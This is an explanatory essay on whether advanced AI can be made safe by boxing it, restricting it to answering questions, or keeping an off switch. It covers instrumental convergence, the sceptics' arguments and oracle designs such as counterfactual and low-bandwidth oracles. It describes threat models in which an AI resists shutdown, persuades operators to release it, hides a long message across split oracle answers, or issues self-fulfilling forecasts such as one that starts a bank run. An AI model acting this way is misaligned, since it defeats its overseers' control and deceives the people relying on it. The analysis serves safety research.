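# Can an advanced AI be made safe by taking away its ability to act?

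## What it means to disable an AI

Disabling an artificial intelligence (AI) system means depriving it of the ability to affect the world, either from the start or once it has begun to cause trouble. The idea is one of the oldest answers to the fear that machines more capable than people might escape human control. Sceptics of that fear usually ask why people couldn't just disable an AI that looks dangerous. A program runs on hardware that people own and reaches the outside world only through connections people have set up.

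The word "disable" covers three different measures, and an argument for one may not support the others. Builders can withhold every means of acting, let the system act only by answering questions, or leave it free to act but keep an off switch, meaning any way to stop a running system. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio answers an imagined sceptic who raises versions of all three. He says that cutting the machine off from networks might help, but its operators would still have to talk to it, and people can be influenced. He thinks building it as a mere tool may be a good idea, but nobody yet knows how to do so reliably. He would be glad if unplugging it worked, but he gives several reasons why it might not.

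### One assistant, three restrictions

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to arrange a week in Lisbon in May. The assistant searches for flights, checks the user's calendar, fills in the airline's form, pays with a stored card and writes to the hotel.

The strictest measure stops all of this. The model may still work out an excellent itinerary, but the result never leaves the machine, and no engineer reads a log of it afterwards. Such a system is a paralysed AI, meaning that it can compute but cannot affect anything outside its computer. A log that somebody reads would be an output channel, meaning any route by which an AI's computation affects the world. Text on a screen is another. No physical computer could be paralysed in the literal sense. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) points out that even a spinning hard drive moves nearby objects by minute distances, and that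 chaotic physics can magnify such disturbances. In practice, the measure has to mean that the system has no route left through which it could bring about one result rather than another. The drawback is that the owner of a paralysed travel assistant still pays for its electricity but never receives an itinerary.

If the assistant may only answer, it can no longer use the browser, the card or the mail account, but it can talk to the user. It writes an itinerary and the user does the booking. This keeps most of the assistant's value but takes some of the user's time. The assistant can still affect the world through the user, who will probably book the airline it recommends.

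With an off switch, the assistant can still search, pay and send messages as before, but the user or the company that runs it can stop it partway through a task. Whether this helps depends on somebody noticing the mistake in time, since stopping the assistant does not undo a ticket purchase it has already made.

The travel assistant is ordinarily an agent, an AI that chooses and carries out actions in pursuit of a goal. Restricted to conversation, it becomes an oracle, an AI whose only permitted action is to answer questions. *Thinking inside the box* (2012) by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, the standard academic treatment, defines an oracle as an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". This definition still counts answering as a way of acting. *Oracle AI*, a reference page on LessWrong, an internet forum where much of this debate has taken place, likewise notes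 that an oracle is never causally isolated, because questions go in and answers come out.

The term "tool AI" is looser than "oracle" and overlaps with it. It refers to an AI that supplies information or plans while humans take every action. Writers tend to picture an oracle as a very intelligent system with the goal of answering well, and a tool as something closer to a route planner, which displays its output and has no goals. Writers disagree about whether a very capable system could be a tool in that sense.

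Containment, or boxing, enforces limits on an AI by isolating it so that only chosen output channels remain. An AI with every channel closed is paralysed, while one with a single text channel can only answer questions. The familiar version is an air gap, which keeps a computer off all networks. Containment does not change the AI's goals, so a contained agent may look identical from outside to a system built with no aim beyond answering.

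### What there is to be afraid of

These measures respond to the worry that a capable system may turn out to be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers or users did not intend. This worry is usually framed in terms of two theses from Nick Bostrom's *The superintelligent will* (2012). The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. If that is right, nobody can count on a system becoming benevolent as it becomes more intelligent. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones.

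An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues because it helps with almost any other goal. The standard example is staying switched on. The travel assistant cannot book the flight if somebody shuts it down first, and the same would be true of a system that designs bridges or trades shares. Money and computing power also help with all of these tasks. The argument holds even if the system has no fear of death or hostility to people.

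Steve Omohundro listed such goals in 2008 under the name "basic AI drives". According to the encyclopedia article *Instrumental convergence*, the list includes self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, self-improvement and acquiring resources. He used "drive" to mean a tendency that will be present unless somebody specifically counteracts it, which leaves open whether designers can learn to do so.

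The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examined the convergence thesis more formally in *Instrumental Divergence*, using decision theory to ask what an agent would tend to do if its basic desires were picked at random. He found a bias towards choices that leave less to chance and, as Bostrom had predicted, a bias towards preserving one's present desires. These results only partly support the thesis. Staying switched on and gathering resources remain plausible instrumental goals for many agents in many situations, but it would be wrong to assume that every intelligent system will pursue them.

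Even in this weaker form, the worry explains why disabling an AI appeals to people. Nobody knows how to guarantee that a very capable system has the right goals, and a system that cannot act does no damage with the wrong ones. The worry also explains why an AI might resist being disabled. An agent with a reason to stay switched on has a reason to interfere with its off switch, and one that gains from resources has a reason to use any channel it has left to get more.

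### From turning off the power to the oracle

Alan Turing briefly mentioned the off switch in a BBC radio talk of May 1951, *Can Digital Computers Think?* He said that even if people could keep thinking machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", they ought to feel greatly humbled as a species. He did not ask whether turning off the power would work. In another talk from about the same time, he expected that machines would at some stage take control, as they do in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872).

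In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener disputed the popular assumption that people can always interfere with a machine they have made. He cited the draughts programs of the day, which could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction. His main argument was that operators must know when to stop a machine, but they learn this at human speed while the machine works at its own, so "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

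Wiener compared the operators' situation to locomotor ataxia, a condition in which a patient has sound muscles but cannot stand because he receives no signals about his body's position. His industrial example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, which bankrupts its owner with unsaleable stock before he learns that he should have halted production six months earlier. The owner could have stopped the factory at any time in those six months, but he saw no reason to, and a better switch would not have given him one. Wiener concluded that people who cannot interfere efficiently with a machine had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. Most later writers on alignment have also focused on the machine's goal rather than the switch.

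*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (I. J. Good, 1966) opens with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of such a machine. Good defined it as a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design even better machines, and people would need to invent nothing further. His one condition was that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This is an odd safeguard because people would be taking advice about control from the machine they needed to control, and they could follow that advice safely only if the machine were already trustworthy.

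By the early 1990s the argument had turned to confinement. The nanotechnology researcher Eric Drexler accepted that superhuman intelligences were coming and posed a threat, but held that people could confine them, physically or by rules, and then examine and use their results safely. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, called confinement "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house, with only limited data access to masters who think a million times more slowly, so that a year of the prisoner's thought takes about 32 seconds of the masters' time. Within a few years of the prisoner's own time, he thought, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to escape.

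The analogy assumes that the prisoner wants to leave and that the masters act on its advice. Neither follows from speed alone. A defender of confinement can reject the first assumption by arguing that the AI has no aim beyond answering the question, and so no reason to escape. The second is much harder to reject, because masters who never act on the advice have no reason to keep a prisoner.

Vinge objected separately to confining a machine with rules built into its mind. He expected that rules strict enough to make a device safe would also make it clearly less able than unrestricted ones, so human competition would favour the dangerous models.

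The name "oracle" came later. LessWrong credits it to Bostrom, and by December 2005 Michael Wilson, a contributor to a mailing list on advanced AI, had described the oracle as Bostrom's preferred option. Bostrom (2005), in *Re: Passive AI*, replied that "preferred" might be too strong, as he had no settled opinion. The oracle attracted him because its goal seemed easier to write down. The rival proposal at the time was to build an AI that would remake the world according to what humanity would want on fuller reflection, which is very hard to specify. An oracle could be told, roughly, to find the most accurate answer it can within five seconds, using specified circuits and sources, and print it on ten pages. People could then ask for cancer drugs, or for advice on how to build the next system more safely.

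Wilson had already raised the main objection in the message Bostrom was replying to, which was that an oracle asked for any plan of action can reshape reality through the person who carries it out. He still thought an oracle would be much easier to build than the alternatives, and would probably reduce risk overall if careful researchers used it in secret. Bostrom accepted that the right to ask questions would have to be limited, but argued that somebody foolish enough to ask an oracle a dangerous question would presumably have built an unsafe world-changing AI directly if there were no oracle.

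Three years later, Yudkowsky reported that people kept reinventing the idea, usually saying that an AI that only answers questions would need no goals. He disagreed, arguing that a system must already be steering towards something to pick a good answer out of all the possible ones.

### Where things stand in late 2026

These writers were all discussing a machine that nobody had built, so they could treat its connections to the world as undecided. That had begun to change when Bengio wrote his FAQ, in the period of GPT-4. Hundreds of millions of people were already using ChatGPT, and Bengio wrote that "the ship has sailed" on isolating it. Others had built Auto-GPT, a program that used the chatbot's answers to decide what to do next and then did it on the internet.

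By late 2026 the leading models routinely work as agents. They operate browsers, write and run software, and act through accounts their users connect, sometimes in large teams. Restricting them to answering questions would take away abilities that people already pay for and rely on. Of the three measures, only the off switch leaves these products unchanged, and it is the subject of the 2026 debate about "kill switches".

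Four positions recur in the argument over these measures. Some people hold that an AI that cannot act is harmless, whatever it computes and whatever its goals are. Others go further and claim that an AI that only answers questions can be useful as well as safe. Bengio was "quite confident" that people could build superhuman oracles of this kind if they were willing to give up agency, because such systems would have no goals and no wish to preserve themselves. Others believe that useful answers are themselves dangerous, as Wilson argued about plans and Vinge about advice. Still others accept that a restriction might work but think it will not last, because somebody will remove it for profit or advantage, or out of malice. Bengio shares this last view while remaining optimistic about oracles. He thought it would not be difficult to write a wrapper that turned a safe oracle back into an agent.

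## The case that an AI that cannot act is harmless

The best-known defenders of the first position, that an AI unable to act is harmless whatever its goals, come from outside AI research. They are the web developer Maciej Cegłowski, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the technology writer Kevin Kelly. They argued that people alarmed about superintelligence, meaning an AI far more intelligent than any person, had mistaken intelligence for power. The case for disabling an AI draws heavily on that argument, although none of the three was designing a sealed machine.

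### Stephen Hawking's cat

In *Superintelligence*, a 2016 talk in Zagreb, Cegłowski asked his audience to imagine Stephen Hawking trying to get his cat into a carrier. Hawking was one of the most famous physicists in the world, but motor neurone disease had left him almost unable to move. Even if he gave up physics and devoted his career to the behaviour of cats, he could not put the cat in the carrier if it did not want to go.

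Cegłowski expected some readers to object that choosing a disabled man was cheating. He replied that a new AI would be in the same position, because it would have no body, only a server to run on, and "would have to talk to people to get what it wants".

In two further examples, the more intelligent side is better able to act. Albert Einstein, whom Cegłowski describes as burly, can grab his cat, but the contest then depends on muscle and claws, and his knowledge of physics doesn't help. In the 1930s, Australian soldiers with truck-mounted machine guns tried to massacre emus, but the birds scattered and survived. These examples have little to do with disabling an AI, because Einstein and the soldiers can act. They suggest instead that intelligence is less useful than its admirers think, even to those who can act. That claim is more doubtful, because people have exterminated many less intelligent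 animals and domesticated others, including cats.

Cegłowski also suggested that an AI far more intelligent than people might be as bad at thinking like a person as people are at thinking like cats. That guess was more natural in 2016 than it is now, because developers train today's leading models on an enormous amount of human writing, and people have no cat writing to learn from.

### Intelligence and the wish to dominate

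Pinker's main argument is that intelligence does not supply motives. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), he defined intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and held that the goal has to come from elsewhere: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." People tend to want dominance because they descend from primates that competed for rank and resources. An engineered system has no such ancestry, so Pinker saw no reason to expect it to disable the safeguards that any sensible engineer would build in.

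Bostrom could accept much of this, since his orthogonality thesis also separates intelligence from goals. The disagreement is about what follows from having any goal at all. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, even an AI that controls the water level behind a dam has a reason to stay switched on. In his 2019 essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker describes the worry that the AI might flood a town to keep the water at the right level. He calls such stories self-refuting because they require engineers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control without testing it, and a machine that can rewire brains but misunderstands a simple instruction. He argues that intelligence includes the ability to weigh conflicting goals and understand what a speaker means.

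This is a good answer to the fear of an AI that takes its orders too literally. It works less well against an AI that understands its orders but learned a different goal in training, which is what most people who now write about misalignment worry about.

In the 2019 essay, Pinker also argues that even an AI that wanted power would remain "an impotent brain in a vat" without human cooperation. To improve itself, it would need faster processors, the infrastructure to supply them and robotic parts to connect it to the world. It could get none of these, he writes, "unless its human victims worked to give it control" of much of the engineered world. He advises against building a malevolent computer that is always on and tamperproof.

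Pinker later attacked the idea of superintelligence more directly. In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson published on his blog in July 2022, Pinker compared the word to "superpower". He argued that anyone can imagine Superman, but no single physiology produces flight, X-ray vision and great strength, and that similarly no single quantity called intelligence produces mastery of everything. Aaronson replied that a 19th-century sceptic could have said the same about a device that plays music, manages money and simulates physics.

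Parts of Pinker's case are out of date. In 2019 he described AI systems as confined to problems that need no stepwise or abstract reasoning, which is no longer true. But the argument that an AI cannot do harm without the means to act does not depend on how intelligent the AI is. It also does not depend on what the AI wants, so it does not require settling the sceptics' disagreement about goals. Cegłowski rejects the orthogonality thesis and expects complex minds to have complex motives, so he thinks a machine built to make paper clips would be more likely to write poems about them. Pinker thinks an AI's goals are whatever its designers put in.

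### Thinking without experiments

Kelly coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds progress back. He introduced it in his blog essay *Thinkism* and repeated the argument in *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), written for *Wired*.

In the first essay, he argues against a scenario that he quotes from believers in a sudden technological takeoff. A smarter-than-human AI absorbs the internet's unused computing power within hours. Within a few more hours, it works out how to design artificial proteins. It emails rush orders to a dozen laboratories that make peptides (short chains of the building blocks of proteins), and two days later a courier delivers the products. When mixed, they assemble themselves into a tiny device that can build more advanced ones.

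Kelly thinks this confuses intelligence with work, and that without experiments and prototypes a machine "can have thoughts but not results". Nobody can discover how cells age by reading and thinking about the existing literature, because it does not contain the answer. Someone has to run experiments, and experiments on living things take months or years because cells grow at their own pace. Physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. Simulations help, but they run faster than the real thing only by leaving something out, and researchers then have to check them against the real thing at its own speed.

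Pinker made the same point in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022), an earlier exchange on Aaronson's blog. Aaronson had imagined a simulated Einstein that runs a thousand times faster than the original, proposes experiments to human physicists, and then waits what feels like an excruciatingly long time for the results. Pinker replied that science is not "deduction from a silicon armchair", and that speeding up scientists a thousandfold would not speed up science as much.

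As a claim about speed, Kelly's argument is persuasive for biology and much of physics. It is weaker for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check many results without waiting for outside events. Whether a system can learn about causes without experimenting is a separate dispute. Kelly accepts that a very intelligent AI would accelerate science, so his argument rules out a takeover in a weekend but not one that takes ten years.

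If an AI needs experiments, people could carry them out for it, as human physicists do in Aaronson's thought experiment. With enough such AIs, he thought, people would have little left to do except "understand and implement the AIs' outputs". He granted that the AIs would still have limited ability to manipulate the physical world.

By 2026 Kelly had conceded a lot about AI's intelligence but still largely rejected thinkism. In *Three Modes of Cognition* (2026), he wrote that language models already have far more book learning than humans, but he thought they lacked a reliable grasp of physical reality and the ability to keep learning from their mistakes. He had also written in the original essay that AIs have to be embodied in the world to be useful. This is awkward for a defender of disabling to quote, because everyone who wants a useful AI then has a reason to give it a body.

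### The argument in three premises

What these writers offer the defender of disabling is a short argument:

1. An AI can harm people only through physical effects outside its computer.
2. To bring about an effect of its choosing, it needs some means of doing so.
3. People decide what means it gets.

If all three are true, people who give an AI no means at all have nothing to fear from it.

The first premise holds if "physical" is defined broadly enough. A forged invoice harms its victim without touching them, but it still reaches them as light from a screen. The only exception is harm inside the machine. Cegłowski mocks the idea that a sufficiently detailed simulation might contain conscious people, so that an ethics board would forbid its owner to switch it off. If he is wrong, a sealed computer could contain a great deal of suffering. That would be serious, but it is not what people worried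 about AI escaping control have in mind.

The second premise also holds, if we ignore the stray vibrations that any real computer gives off. The peptide scenario is a useful test because it sounds like a story about pure intelligence. But the AI in it needs a network connection, an email account, some way of paying, a dozen laboratories willing to fill its orders, a courier and somebody to mix the proteins. Without the network connection, its plan fails within the first hour. Vinge's prisoner likewise gets out only because its masters act on its advice. Critics of disabling do not dispute this, and they concede that a sealed machine nobody consults does nothing.

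The third premise is true at first, when the builders decide which cables to connect. It can stay true if the machine is completely paralysed, for two reasons. First, the rule is simple, so anyone who finds a connection knows it should not be there. Second, the machine has no way to ask for anything, so it cannot persuade its owners to change their minds, though they may still do so for their own reasons.

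Once the AI is allowed to speak, the third premise becomes much harder to rely on. People still decide what else the AI gets, but they now consider its answers when they decide. If a company asks its AI how to speed up a project, the AI may answer that it would work faster with access to the company's files. This may be excellent advice, and the company is free to ignore it, but the AI has begun to influence the decision that was supposed to limit it.

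### What Hawking could do

The main reply to Cegłowski is that Hawking could have asked somebody else to put the cat in the carrier, and could have got many other things done the same way. He worked through a speech synthesiser and a succession of assistants, yet millions of people bought his books, and few able-bodied physicists have had as much effect on what the public thinks about.

Hawking could not lift a cat, but he helped to set the subject of the sceptics' own essays. Pinker wrote his in reply to a question that Edge.org put to nearly 200 intellectuals in 2015. The prompt, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI risk, reproduced in *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI* (2015), mentions that Hawking had recently "made international headlines" with a warning about AI. Cegłowski names Hawking first among the people who find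 the case for alarm persuasive. Kelly also lists Hawking first among the worried experts when he explains why audiences keep asking him whether AI will wipe them out.

The example therefore shows that Hawking depended on other people, not that he was powerless. Pinker's 2019 essay makes this hard for him to deny. Its theme is that ideas move history as surely as physical forces move the planets, because people who hold them behave differently. He uses this to argue that liberal norms and institutions can tame dangerous technology. But if ideas have that much power, a machine whose ideas people read is not an impotent brain in a vat. In his 2022 exchange with Aaronson, Pinker also listed systems designed to fool people among the real dangers of AI.

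The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the most recent version of the sceptical case in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026). He observes that physicists do not run the world, and that Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor. Donald Trump's power comes from a government that hundreds of millions of people consider legitimate, and owes little to how well his brain performs in isolation. Patel thinks power mostly comes from having enough trust and authority that many people will work with you. This explains power better than the cat example does, but it is less reassuring, because people can give an AI trust and authority without connecting it to a single machine. Patel does not conclude that AI is harmless, and he expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else through ordinary business.

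### Whether people would refuse

The sceptics can answer that people who could act for an AI can also refuse. Cegłowski ended his talk by recommending the cat as a model: "don't let the geniuses running your industry talk you into anything". *AI Can't Beat Stupid*, an essay in the magazine *The New Atlantis*, complains that stories of AI catastrophe come from intellectuals who have not learned how often clever plans fail when other people are involved.

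Cegłowski describes himself as "an incredibly persuadable person". He used to drive home through the Vermont woods listening to late-night radio and arrive half convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. His remedy was to stop judging strange arguments only on their merits. If visitors in robes and beads make an unanswerable case that a UFO is coming, the robes are a good enough reason to send them away. On this view, people can refuse a superintelligent adviser even if they can't refute its arguments, much as a cat can refuse a person whose words it doesn't understand.

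Refusal works when people can see that something is wrong. In the peptide scenario, each laboratory receives a rush order for a product it sells every week. No technician has to resist an argument, and none of them sees the other eleven orders. To refuse, somebody would have to notice that a dozen ordinary requests belong together and understand what the products do when mixed. Wiener's factory owner had the same trouble with a much simpler machine. A commenter on Patel's essay suggested that thousands of nearly identical AI copies working together might pursue their aims in ways that people could not prevent or perhaps even detect.

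The sceptics' answer assumes that people will notice when a request matters, that they will understand it well enough to judge, and that enough of them will refuse. How many is enough depends on the request. Building a chip factory takes the cooperation of thousands of people, any of whom might ask questions, whereas copying a file onto a memory stick takes one person. Pinker's argument is therefore much stronger against an AI that needs new factories than against one that needs a small favour.

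People could protect themselves more thoroughly by refusing all of the machine's advice. They would avoid the bad advice but lose the benefit of the good, which is why critics call complete paralysis safe but useless. The three premises establish that complete paralysis is safe, but they don't cover a chemist who asks the machine for a new drug, reads the recipe and has to decide whether to make it.

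## Designs for an AI that only answers questions

An oracle is an AI that only answers questions, and its designers want those answers to be useful. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017) summarises the hope that an oracle's builders might be able to postpone giving a machine human values, and could ask the oracle for help with that problem in the meantime. Designers try to make an oracle's answers trustworthy by limiting what it can say or by removing any reason it might have to mislead.

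### The 2012 blueprint

*Thinking inside the box*, by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, assumes an AI that runs on hardware in one confined place. The AI gets its background knowledge from a read-only database, takes questions from a human operator and replies through a single narrow channel, such as a text display. The operators can switch it off and return it to an earlier state between questions. "The box" means everything the AI controls or could come to control, so if it took over a robot in the next room, the robot would become part of the box.

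Their safeguards act on the machine's physical surroundings, its information or its goals. The physical ones, such as a secure building and a ban on robot arms, do little against an AI that can persuade someone to let it out. In a passage that Sarma and Hay quote, the 2012 paper warns that an advanced oracle "can literally offer us the world", including an end to poverty, war and disease, so even an unselfish operator could be tempted to release it.

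Controls on information are meant to make such persuasion harder. Operators can accept only yes-or-no answers, or run the AI inside a simulated world and watch how it behaves as its abilities grow. They can also reset it after every question, so that it cannot use many conversations to persuade the same person, but then it also forgets everything useful that the user told it.

If the oracle's only goal is to answer accurately, the other safeguards have less to prevent. But accuracy is hard to define. If somebody asks what a new drug would do to patients, a description of every molecule in every patient would be accurate but unusable. A one-page answer has to leave almost everything out, so it can mislead even if every sentence is true. The designers therefore have to reward answers that give the reader a true picture of what matters. To do this, the oracle must predict what the reader will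 believe after reading and know what the reader cares about, which is the same knowledge anyone would need to manipulate the reader.

The paper concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but "still remains potentially dangerous". Later designers narrowed the problem by focusing on forecasts. If the oracle answers with a number and the event either happens or doesn't, accuracy can be defined exactly, but rewarding it can still give the oracle a reason to influence events.

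### How a reward for accuracy can favour a bank run

Forecasters are usually graded with a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives them the best expected score when they report what they believe. Under squared error, a common scoring rule, the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and the forecaster's penalty is the square of the difference between the outcome and the forecast.

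Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, split the expected penalty into two parts. If the true probability is p and the forecast is f, the penalty is

(p − f)² + p(1 − p).

The first part measures how wrong the forecast is. The second measures how unpredictable the event is, and is largest for an event as uncertain as a coin toss. When the forecast has no effect on the event, the forecaster can reduce only the first part, and does so by forecasting honestly.

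Now suppose an oracle publishes the probability that a certain bank will fail this month. If it announces 5%, most depositors leave their money where it is, and the true probability is 5%. If it announces 99%, they rush to withdraw, and the true probability is 99%. Both forecasts are self-consistent, meaning that each is correct once people have heard it. The first part of the penalty is therefore zero for both, and only the second part separates them:

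- announcing 5% gives an expected penalty of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475;
- announcing 99% gives an expected penalty of 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099.

An oracle that minimises its expected penalty will announce 99%, and the bank will almost certainly fail. The forecast is accurate, and the oracle chooses it because the expected penalty is lower when the outcome is more certain. The depositors' welfare does not affect the penalty. If the reassuring forecast had been 0.5% instead of 5%, its expected penalty would have been about 0.005, so the oracle would have announced that forecast and the bank would almost certainly have survived.

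Social scientists had discussed self-fulfilling forecasts for decades before anyone applied the idea to oracles. Machine-learning researchers now call a forecast "performative" if it changes what it forecasts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, traces the word to the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance performs an action, such as making a promise.

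An oracle may also gain by announcing a false forecast. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, gave a formula for a bank run in which forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate once announced. Under squared error, the 10% and 90% forecasts tie with an expected penalty of 0.09. But if the oracle announces that a run is certain, the announcement itself makes the true probability 94.6%, and the expected penalty falls to 0.054, the lowest for any forecast.

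They proved that when forecasts influence outcomes, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast almost never matches the probability it produces, whichever smooth proper scoring rule is used. If an event has only two possible outcomes and there is a limit on how strongly the forecast affects it, a specially built rule can make the mismatch arbitrarily small. However, such a rule has to make the stakes enormously higher at some probabilities than at others, and the oracle may still prefer one self-consistent forecast to another. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the mismatch arbitrarily small.

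All of this assumes an oracle that compares possible answers by the score each would bring. Ordinary training on historical records does not directly reward this, because the outcomes were settled before the model made its forecasts. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists ways the behaviour could arise anyway. A model might learn to search through candidate answers for the one with the best expected score. Competition between companies, or a training method that keeps the best-scoring models, could favour models that steer outcomes, even if nobody intends it. A model trained only on the past might also generalise badly once it can influence what it predicts. Developers might also build powerful models by a method other than today's step-by-step adjustment.

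It is uncertain how far a pure predictor could take this. According to *Predicting perverse donors*, a LessWrong post, it depends on whether strange outcomes are more self-confirming than ordinary ones and whether the AI can search well enough to find them. A bank run is easy to find because everybody already knows that rumours can start one.

### Paying only for answers that nobody reads

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed two designs meant to be both safe and useful. They assumed the worst case instead of trying to estimate how persuasive an oracle might be. Their oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, wants to escape, and would get the highest possible reward for doing so. At least one message it could write would persuade people to release it. They also assumed that the box itself is perfect, so the oracle can escape only through its messages.

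One easy way to remove an oracle's incentive to manipulate its reader is to end its session before anybody reads the answer. But then the oracle also gains nothing by answering well. The counterfactual oracle is designed to solve this problem.

Suppose the operators want to know a company's profit next year. The oracle writes down a forecast, and a random device then determines whether anyone will read it. In most cases, perhaps 99 out of 100, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero and then read the forecast. In the remaining cases, which the paper calls erasures, nobody reads it. An automatic system stores the forecast, waits a year for the company's results and rewards the oracle according to how close the forecast was.

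The reward is R = I_E S(F, o), where F is the quantity in question, o is the oracle's output, S is a proper scoring rule, and I_E is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 if there is not. The oracle has no information about which case will occur, so it must give one output for both. An output that people read earns no reward, so only the erasure case affects which output is best. If S is based on squared error, the output with the best expected score is the average value F would take in an erasure. Nobody reads the forecast in that case, so it cannot alter the average.

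The oracle therefore gains nothing by writing a message that would persuade people to release it. If people read the message, the session is over and the reward is already fixed at zero, and a message nobody reads can't persuade anyone. In the bank example, announcing 99% could start a run only in the cases where the oracle gets no reward. In the erased cases, the depositors have heard no forecast, so 99% would be a bad guess.

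This argument holds only if the oracle pursues nothing but the reward its designers set for the current session. If it learned some other goal in training, such as having more copies of itself in use, it could again have a reason to manipulate readers. The automatic system must also be impossible to manipulate, since it alone reads the forecast in an erasure.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design's mathematics on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. If nobody saw the forecast, profits ranged from 25 for the first company down to 0 for the last. If the public saw it, investors and customers reacted, and the company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have earned plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned only from cases where nobody saw the forecast. Its error in those cases fell to zero, but its error on published forecasts did not.

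For example, suppose a company would earn 6 if no forecast were published. The trained network forecasts 6, which is correct if the forecast is erased. If the forecast is published, the company earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. A public forecast x would be correct only if x = 4.2 + 0.6x, which gives x = 10.5. This oracle would not forecast 10.5, because it learned to predict what would happen if nobody saw its forecast.

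The experiment shows how much accuracy the design loses, but it cannot test the design's safety, because a network with one hidden layer of 128 units could not have manipulated anybody. The case for safety therefore depends on the argument about rewards. The loss of accuracy varies with the question. A forecast of next week's rainfall will be just as accurate after people hear it, but an investor who relies on the forecast of 6 will underestimate the company by nearly a quarter. In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) objects that such an answer "describes the wrong world", because anyone who reads it knows that the assumption behind it is false.

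The design also works only for questions whose answers a machine can check. If doctors ask whether a treatment will work, somebody has to try the treatment in the erased cases too, without having seen the oracle's advice, so that the automatic system has a result to compare with the answer. The oracle therefore gets no useful reward for questions about things the operators would never do without encouragement, such as building an unfamiliar kind of reactor.

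Operators who still want an answer after an erasure may also be tempted to ask again. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question. The first oracle might predict that people will read the second one's answer, and then its forecast would no longer describe a world without forecasts. A similar problem could arise if two companies each run a counterfactual oracle. If one company erases its forecast while its rival publishes, its oracle learns from a world that the rival has already influenced.

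### Choosing answers from a short list

People read the low-bandwidth oracle's answers, but it can choose them only from a list that its designers believe to be safe. In the extreme case, the list contains only "yes" and "no". Even a superintelligence would struggle to persuade someone to release it with one word when that person already knows the two possible words. For longer answers, the designers estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter answers.

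Nobody has to define accuracy in advance. Suppose a foundation has a list of research projects and wants to know which is most likely to succeed. It can fund the oracle's pick and another project chosen at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its pick turned out. The foundation can judge for itself what "better" means. This question would be harder for a counterfactual oracle, because its automatic system needs a measurable result.

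Even if every answer on the list is safe on its own, a series of them may not be. Suppose designers are confident that no 5-bit message is dangerous. There are only 32 such messages, so the designers could check each one. They now have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits, so they ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second half. Each oracle still chooses from the 32 safe messages, but together they can produce 32 × 32 = 1,024 combinations, which nobody has checked. If one combination would lead the operators to release both oracles, each oracle can supply its half without communicating with the other, as long as each can work out what the other will do.

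Armstrong and O'Rourke allow the operators to split a question only if they can verify the first half before they ask for the second. The operators run the first oracle, check its answer, give it its reward and shut it down before starting the next. The first oracle then has nothing to gain from what the second one does. If the two halves make sense only together, the operators have to reward both oracles at the end, which gives the oracles a reason to cooperate.

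A single oracle that answers many questions poses the same danger if it maximizes its total reward, because it could spread a long message over many short replies. The low-bandwidth oracle must therefore be episodic, meaning that it maximizes only its reward for the current answer. Most people would want to consult an expert adviser in a long conversation with follow-up questions, but an episodic oracle can't be rewarded for the outcome of the whole conversation.

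The short list also doesn't prevent self-fulfilling forecasts. A yes-or-no answer about whether a bank will fail can be enough to start a run on it. If the oracle names the share it expects to do best this week, investors may buy that share and make the answer correct. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions whose correct answer stays the same whether or not anyone hears it. They consider questions worst when naming an unlikely outcome is enough to make it likely.

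Mathematics fits the recommendation well because users can check an oracle's proof instead of trusting it, and checking a proof is usually easier than finding one. Sarma and Hay regarded computer algebra systems, programs that solve equations and do similar calculations, as primitive oracles for mathematics. They suggested starting with these systems and connecting them to theorem provers, which verify every step of an argument from stated axioms. A chemist could not check a drug recipe this way, because a proof cannot establish how a patient will react. Sarma and Hay also warned that a mathematical oracle with hidden flaws could become dangerous as a component of a more general AI, which might exploit the flaws to mislead its user.

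### Honest forecasts for people who will hear them

Most questions that governments and companies care about are harder to handle than theorems. People ask for a forecast because they intend to act on it, and later researchers have tried to reward honest answers even when people will act on them.

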